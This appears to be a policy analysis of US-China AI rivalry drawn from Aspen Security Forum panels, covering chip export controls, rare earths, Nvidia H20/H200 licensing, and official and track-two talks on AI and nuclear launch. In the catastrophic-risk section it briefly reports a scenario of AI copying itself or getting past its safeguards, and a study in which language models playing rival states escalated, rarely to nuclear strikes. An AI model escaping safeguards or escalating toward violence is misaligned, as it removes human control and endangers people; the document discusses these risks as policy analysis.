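Schmidt's example shows that controls need not ruin a chip designer, but it doesn't show how much more research Nvidia or anyone else would have done with Chinese revenue. Manuel's distinction seems useful to me here. When AI chips are in short supply, Nvidia loses little because it can sell to American customers the chips it can't sell to Chinese ones. A toolmaker can't so easily replace a Chinese chip factory as a customer, and Schmidt and Estevez valued the controls on tools most.

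Biegun thought the damage depended on what allies did. He said it won't help American companies if European, Japanese or Korean firms take the sales the Americans have given up. Allied markets could make up for some of the lost business, but he recalled that European technology leaders were alarmed by the idea of more American companies in their market. He also worried that broad tariffs on friendly countries would make it hard to ask them for help with controls.

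He also asked for clear limits. A company can raise its prices to cover more expensive labour or materials, but it can't do that for a risk nobody has defined. Without a stable line between permitted and forbidden trade, he expected companies to skip "de-risking" and leave China altogether. The US has since tightened and loosened its rules several times, creating the uncertainty he warned about.

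### Rare earths and the price of retaliation

China also has a chokepoint: it dominates the mining and refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In 2025 it restricted their export during the trade fight with Washington. Sevastopulo raised this in Aspen Security Forum's *Charting a Course in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). He said China had mostly held back when Biden imposed export controls, but now perhaps had the United States "over a barrel". China had also restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, so he asked what Washington had done with 15 years' warning.

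Nicholas Burns disagreed that China had outplayed Trump. China withheld rare earths, the United States withheld ethane and semiconductor parts, and the two sides reached a truce. But he conceded that the United States had been slow to prepare, saying that Americans had underestimated China's speed and strength in economic coercion.

Kevin Rudd explained why rivals had not appeared. The United States has plenty of the minerals in the ground, but its permitting process impedes mining and processing. Whenever a competitor emerges elsewhere, China cuts prices until the newcomer can't survive. Still, he thought China had made a "fundamental error by overplaying its hand", because the shock had finally pushed America and its allies to act. He said Australia could produce and refine 35 of the 50 minerals the United States lists as critical, and he expected the allies to be in a much stronger position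 by the 2028 election.

So far the evidence favours Sevastopulo. In December 2025 Michael Pillsbury gave China an "A-plus" for its rare earth licensing system. China had told Washington that, since the US was always asking it to control sensitive exports, it would now do so, and that processing the licences would take a year or two. In July 2026 Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, told the Forum that China had 75 percent of the world's critical mineral refining capacity. A week later the US Trade Representative told senators that the supply was still too small, according to *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (Seth, 2026). Rudd's deadline is two years away, but until his alternative supplies arrive, every new chip control carries a risk that it didn't carry in 2022.

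### The H20 and H200 decisions

The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, during the week of the Forum. The H20 is slower than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025) describes an August deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell a range of chips to China if they paid the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Chhabra didn't mention the H20 when he called for export controls at Aspen on 17 July.

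Two days after Trump announced that he would allow sales of the stronger H200 as well, Manuel told the Washington panel that it was "a mistake to let the H-200 go". The moderator, Steve Clemons, raised the usual defence that China will stay dependent on America if it runs on American chips. She replied that the Chinese were racing to replace American technology anyway and would take the good American chips in the meantime.

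She gave the administration a "mixed scorecard" overall. She approved of its work on power permits, defence purchasing and AI in schools, and criticised the research cuts and the chip decision. She also thought the Biden administration had controlled somewhat too much. Her fellow panellists didn't discuss the H200. Pillsbury defended Trump's calmer approach to Xi Jinping, and Biegun warned that a deal with China might break the American consensus on China policy.

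Jamieson Greer discussed export controls at Aspen in July 2026, but the Aspen Security Forum recap quotes him only on trade more broadly. He said America had lost its edge in manufacturing and needed to keep its edge in services. In November he told CNBC that export controls "are important to us", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USTR Greer signals no softening on export controls for chips* (2026). One short remark is weak evidence for that headline, though the rule on remote access followed within days.

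### Where chip sales to China stand

Washington has approved far more chips than China has received. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

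But the same records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

One reason is that Beijing restricts imports of the H200. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the Chinese government had let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. The US apparently allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, but their government is protecting domestic chipmakers, and its restrictions now have some of the effect of American export controls. This is a problem for Clemons's argument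 about dependence, because Beijing sees the danger of relying on American chips and is refusing most of them. It also means that the H200 decision has so far done less harm than Manuel feared, though more of the licensed chips could still be delivered if Beijing relents.

Export controls could still tighten or loosen. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Congress moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing objected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling to China, resigned in November.

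Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Trump makes deals and lets Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at seven to one in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five to one, or to three to one if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. If Washington instead enforces its rules strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the advantage reaches twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it rises to seventeen to one if Chinese chipmaking struggles, but falls to five to one if it does well. Strict controls would therefore make a much larger difference if China's chip industry struggles than if it succeeds. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

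## Talking to Beijing, and the place of catastrophic risk

Export controls and faster building are both meant to put the United States ahead of China. Some speakers at Aspen also wanted the two countries to talk, because an accident or a war could hurt both, whichever had the better AI. They were partly worried about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm, either through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions. Most of them drew on the history of nuclear weapons to discuss it.

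### Schmidt's "no surprises" rule

Eric Schmidt made this case on 22 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, on a panel that the Aspen Security Forum's *A New Frontier* (2022) lists with Brad Smith of Microsoft and Senator Mark Warner. Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes* reports that he said the nuclear powers worked out a "no surprises" rule about tests in the 1950s and 1960s. Without something similar for AI, he argued, each country might see the other preparing, assume the worst and start preparing too. He complained that nobody was working on this. AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach to AI* reports that he asked who in the American government would negotiate a treaty on AI surprises and, on the Chinese side, "Who do we call?"

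Schmidt saw no conflict between talks and competition. In an essay that year, he wrote that rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities "even as they compete". He had already recommended restricting China's chips.

Vice found the nuclear comparison bizarre. It pointed out that AI can't level a city, and that the nuclear treaties came only after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and decades of test explosions. The point about the treaties is stronger, because no AI disaster has yet prompted governments to agree to similar limits.

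By 2025 Schmidt was proposing a form of deterrence that relied less on trust, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which he described in a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang (Fortune, 2025). If one country tried to gain dominance by building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. The two governments would still need to communicate, because one that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

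### Keeping AI away from the nuclear button

A year after Schmidt's remarks, David Sanger of The New York Times moderated a panel on arms control at the Aspen Security Forum. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's arms control chief, said that new technologies often don't suit traditional treaties, and that governments should start with norms, meaning shared standards of behaviour. She cited a commitment not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles, which 155 countries had backed at the United Nations and nine had opposed. In February 2023 she had announced a declaration on the military use of AI. It included the principle that humans should take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the United States, Britain and France had already accepted. China did not join the declaration.

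Anja Manuel thought nuclear launch was the right place to start because everyone could agree on it. She said John Allen, a retired general who had led the Brookings Institution, had spent a couple of years in a quiet track two dialogue (unofficial talks between former officials and experts). She said the Chinese participants had agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions.

She also argued that the United States should be "magnanimous" because it was ahead. In 1946 it had proposed putting nuclear technology partly under UN control, though she acknowledged that the first real nuclear arms control treaty came only in 1963. That history supports starting early, but it also shows how much can happen before diplomacy works, since both superpowers built hydrogen bombs in those 17 years.

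Even the limited promise about nuclear launch doesn't address how much time a person would have to decide. Sanger distinguished a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, from one "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can step in. Mark Esper, the former defense secretary, accepted a person on the loop for a warship's automatic guns but wanted one in the loop for nuclear decisions. He also wanted AI to search military data for signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear attack. Sanger pointed out that if both sides use AI to speed up their decisions, the person in the loop has less time to think.

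### What the Chinese ambassador wanted

Xie Feng, China's new ambassador in Washington, had spoken two days before that panel, in an interview moderated by Steve Clemons. He complained about the chip controls, comparing them to making a rival wear "outdated swimwear in a swimming contest" while wearing a Speedo yourself, as quoted in Fox Business' *China doesn’t want trade war with US but will retaliate*.

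In the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Xie Feng* (2023), the ambassador named AI as an area where the two countries could cooperate. But the "concrete, small steps" he suggested were measures such as more flights, a softer travel advisory and a renewed science agreement. He also wanted Washington to take Chinese companies and people off its sanctions lists. He said the two governments once had 100 to 200 regular dialogues, blamed the United States for stalling them since 2018, and proposed restarting 15 or 30 of them.

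Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a different Chinese objection in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Jake Sullivan* (2023). He said Beijing resisted "guardrails" such as military hotlines because it thought they would encourage the United States to take more risks near China, much as a seatbelt leads a driver to go faster and then crash. He stressed that he was paraphrasing Beijing's general attitude, not quoting anyone, and replied that seatbelts save lives. He also told the Forum that the lack of nuclear risk-reduction talks with China was "inherently destabilizing", as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

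The seatbelt objection makes some sense for ships and aircraft, since the stronger navy may be more restrained when it is unsure what a collision might lead to. The objection works less well for AI. A limit on the most advanced models would restrict the United States more than China while the United States leads, so Beijing has a reason to want one and Washington has a reason to hesitate.

### Geneva, Lima and track two

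Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, co-led the American delegation. According to the two governments' summaries, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

Two months later, Manuel told the Aspen Security Forum that the military talks revived at Woodside were extremely important, but that the new dialogues on AI and fentanyl "aren't progressing as well". AI talks with Beijing did not come up in the forum's *Fireside Chat with Jake Sullivan* (2024), three days after her panel. Biden left office without a second round of AI talks.

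On Manuel's panel, Stephen Biegun made the broader argument for engagement. He said Europeans want to cooperate with China where possible, compete where necessary and oppose it where required. He thought the United States instead needed to "deter, to compete and to engage". He argued that trade gives both countries more to lose from aggression, and that officials who wanted to decouple were underestimating this. He also said "a switch went on in Beijing" in 2023, after which dozens of Chinese former officers, diplomats and experts began meeting American counterparts. He argued that even unofficial signals help shape policymakers' decisions.

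Official talks were more fragile. On 17 July 2024, the day after Biegun spoke, China suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Allen's group had reached much the same agreement at least 16 months earlier. This is the best evidence that track two talks can help, but Jenkins and other officials had also been promoting the idea, so it's hard to know how much the unofficial talks contributed.

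In December 2025, Michael Pillsbury told the Aspen Security Forum that the Biden team deserved some credit for getting the president to say "a couple sentences", but that little had come of them. He said both countries' armed forces already used AI in weapon systems, and the people in charge of nuclear forces believed AI could help them recognise a real attack and choose a response. He feared that AI would one day mistakenly recommend firing.

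Biegun was about to fly to China with Admiral Mike Mullen for another round of track two talks on nuclear stability. He had become less hopeful, and said such talks make no progress "if they don't connect to official level engagements". He thought Washington wanted official nuclear talks but wasn't sure China would agree to them. Manuel added that China kept purging the generals in charge of its nuclear forces, so Americans didn't know who they would be dealing with. She still wanted the talks to continue, to avoid misunderstandings.

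The two countries also struggled with simpler kinds of communication. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Nicholas Burns* (2025), the former ambassador recalled that during the balloon crisis of 2023 China's military refused to speak to the American defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A later agreement between Biden and Xi led to a couple of meetings between regional commanders. Burns wanted each country to have people the other could call "at three in the morning". In December, three years after Schmidt asked whom to call, former congresswoman Jane Harman said from the audience that the two governments had never really implemented the hotline Biden and Xi had discussed.

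### Distrust, verification and speed

No speaker in these sessions argued outright that the United States should refuse to talk to China about AI. Esper came closest in 2023, but even he wanted China to join New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, because Washington would learn more about Chinese weapons from its inspections. He would accept a treaty only if it served American security and Washington could verify it. Russia, he said, was cheating on "most, if not all" of its treaties. He thought that the United States had an advantage in AI but wasn't moving fast enough, and that treaties couldn't keep up with the technology.

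Other speakers gave reasons to distrust Beijing without opposing talks. Pillsbury recalled that China had implied it would attend nuclear talks in Vienna and then stayed away. He dated this to June 2019, but the talks were in June 2020. Burns said Chinese officials told him they were neutral in the Ukraine war while China supplied about 90 percent of the microelectronics that Russia's defence industry needed. Neither case involved AI, but both suggest that Washington would want to verify any promise Beijing made about it.

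Compliance with an AI agreement would be hard to verify. Jenkins, who supported agreements, said verification was "not there yet". Satellites can count missile silos, but a trained model is a file that people can copy, and the same chips can run a shopping assistant or help design a weapon. Manuel said governments could restrict chips and perhaps the largest models, but not every algorithm or open-source system.

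Compute is easier to observe than software. If Epoch AI could assess Huawei's Horinger site from outside, each government can probably tell roughly how much compute the other has in its largest data centres. A government would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside to learn what the other's computers are doing. The promise about nuclear launch would be even harder to verify, because it concerns software in some of the most secret systems either country has.

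Manuel answered that people still steal and commit murder, yet we have laws against both. This is a good argument for norms that each side would benefit from following even if the other didn't, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch. It's a weaker argument for a cap on AI capabilities, because the side that cheated might gain a decisive lead.

Another fear is that talks would slow the United States down. Sanger recalled the 15 months of negotiation before the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and a detailed AI agreement that took as long could be out of date before anyone signed it. Nobody on stage argued that pausing for negotiations would set the leader back more than the follower, and the talks so far offer little support for that argument. The Geneva meeting lasted a day, and Washington tightened its chip controls about two weeks after Lima.

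### Talking about danger during a race

In July 2023, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, told the Forum that "we actually don't have tools and methods today" to know whether an AI model is safe and effective. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she listed four kinds of risk: to truth and democracy, to safety and security, to privacy and civil rights, and to jobs. She did not list AI escaping human control separately, and she compared some of the philosophical discussion to a freshman dorm room at midnight. Former senator Heidi Heitkamp blamed the media for "saying boo" about AI and wanted less talk of fear.

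Two days later, on the arms control panel, Manuel warned that AI could write malicious code, guide swarms of killer drones and help people make poisons. She said researchers in Switzerland had recently asked an AI for toxic substances and got 40,000 within hours. In fact an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, ran the experiment for a Swiss conference and published it in 2022. The software produced designs, and the company made none of the chemicals.

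Manuel gave the Forum's clearest account of catastrophic risk in July 2025. She described a possible "9/11 of AI", in which terrorists or other non-state actors use AI's scientific expertise to do physical harm, perhaps with a weapon of mass destruction. She also described a "Chernobyl of AI", in which the technology itself would do the damage by copying itself or getting past its safeguards in ways nobody intended. She said neither was inevitable and called for safety testing before a disaster. She praised Britain's AI Safety Institute, which she thought had started three or four years earlier, although it was less than two years old.

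Minutes after predicting that China would reach parity that year, she said that Chinese scientists "are also deeply worried". This is true of some prominent ones. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had signed joint statements with Western researchers about the danger of losing control of AI.

Her two scenarios call for different kinds of cooperation. Preventing a "9/11" would require both countries to have safeguards on their most capable models, especially open ones, because terrorists could choose whichever was least protected. Chernobyl better supports Schmidt's rule. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the accident while radiation spread across Europe, and five months after the accident governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The United States and China could agree to warn each other about AI accidents without revealing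 how to build the systems.

On the same panel, Kent Walker of Google discussed alignment, or making sure a model does what its makers want, "whether that's ordering one pizza instead of 10 pizzas" or avoiding grievous harm. He said Google built guardrails into its models, had teams try to break them, and once held back part of its research on recognising speech at a distance because others might use it for surveillance. These measures depend on each company's choices. Walker had said in 2023 that some security risks would probably need international frameworks.

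Katrina Mulligan told the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025 that when she joined OpenAI about 18 months earlier, she and others talked about risk "all the time" from "a defensive crouch". They were now also asking what would happen if the country missed the opportunity, which she thought was closer to the right balance. When people asked her about the biggest risk from AI, she told them it was "keeping on doing things the same way".

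She was talking about government's failure to adopt AI, and she didn't dismiss other dangers. She advised against starting with the battlefield, and wanted government to see inside the most advanced models before companies released them. But when asked what AI might do, she answered with the risk of moving too slowly, as people who see AI as a race often do. Chhabra, who had helped to lead the Geneva delegation, supported the pursuit of "AI dominance" on the same panel and didn't mention talks with China.

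Emma Belcher, president of Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear danger, returned the panel to catastrophic risk. She said recent studies had found that war games relying on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often, and asked Mulligan to comment. Belcher may have had in mind *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play rival countries. All five escalated, in rare cases to nuclear strikes.

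Mulligan said she didn't know the studies, but that OpenAI had hosted a war game at Aspen that week and it "didn't lead to that outcome". One war game is very weak evidence against a pattern across many simulations, particularly if nuclear strikes are rare. Mulligan then described how OpenAI had put a model on a classified government supercomputer, where it could help the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. That could be valuable, but it didn't answer Belcher's question.

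The title of the July 2026 panel in the Aspen Security Forum's *What's Next* (2026) referred to AI's effect on safety. The Forum's recap mentions quantum technology, decryption and AI-enabled cyberattacks, and quotes David van Weel, a European security minister, complaining that "we've been scaring people about AI". Heitkamp had made the same complaint three years earlier, though one quotation can't represent the whole 2026 panel.

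### Would Beijing engage?

Trump has put more faith in his personal relationship with Xi than in formal dialogues. Pillsbury said in December 2025 that the two had exchanged letters of up to five pages, but that Chinese officials struggled to work out what Trump wanted, including whether he cared about nuclear talks. China's official account of their October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. That suggests Beijing was open to talks, though the offer was easy to make.

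The July 2026 China panel discussed the results of the Trump–Xi meetings, according to the Aspen Security Forum. Trump's officials issued the rule on remote access to chips on the day he left to meet Xi again in November. To Beijing, this looks much like 2023, when Xie heard Americans invite cooperation while restricting Chinese technology.

China also wants to discuss AI in larger groups. A global AI conference opened in Shanghai on the last day of the 2026 Forum. Xi's keynote put risk prevention and control first, according to The Star's *A proposed solution for global AI governance* (2026), a reader's letter that praised the speech. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) argues that AI governance shouldn't become a tool for "technological containment". The centre was also the Chinese partner in Allen's track two dialogue, so people who object to the controls may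 still be willing to talk. Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* reports that three prominent Chinese scholars all supported a framework centred on the United Nations, but it also found deep scepticism that such ideas would produce effective governance.

China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of risk.

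Beijing's signature makes it harder to argue that only Americans worry about losing control of AI. It is stronger evidence than Manuel's remark about Chinese scientists because it came from the government. But a government can take a danger seriously and still prefer to deal with it alone or through the UN. It would be more telling if Beijing agreed to report AI accidents, or to let inspectors into its data centres, while the American chip controls stayed in force. Xie's priorities in 2023 and China's complaints in Geneva suggest that Beijing would first ask for the controls to be loosened.
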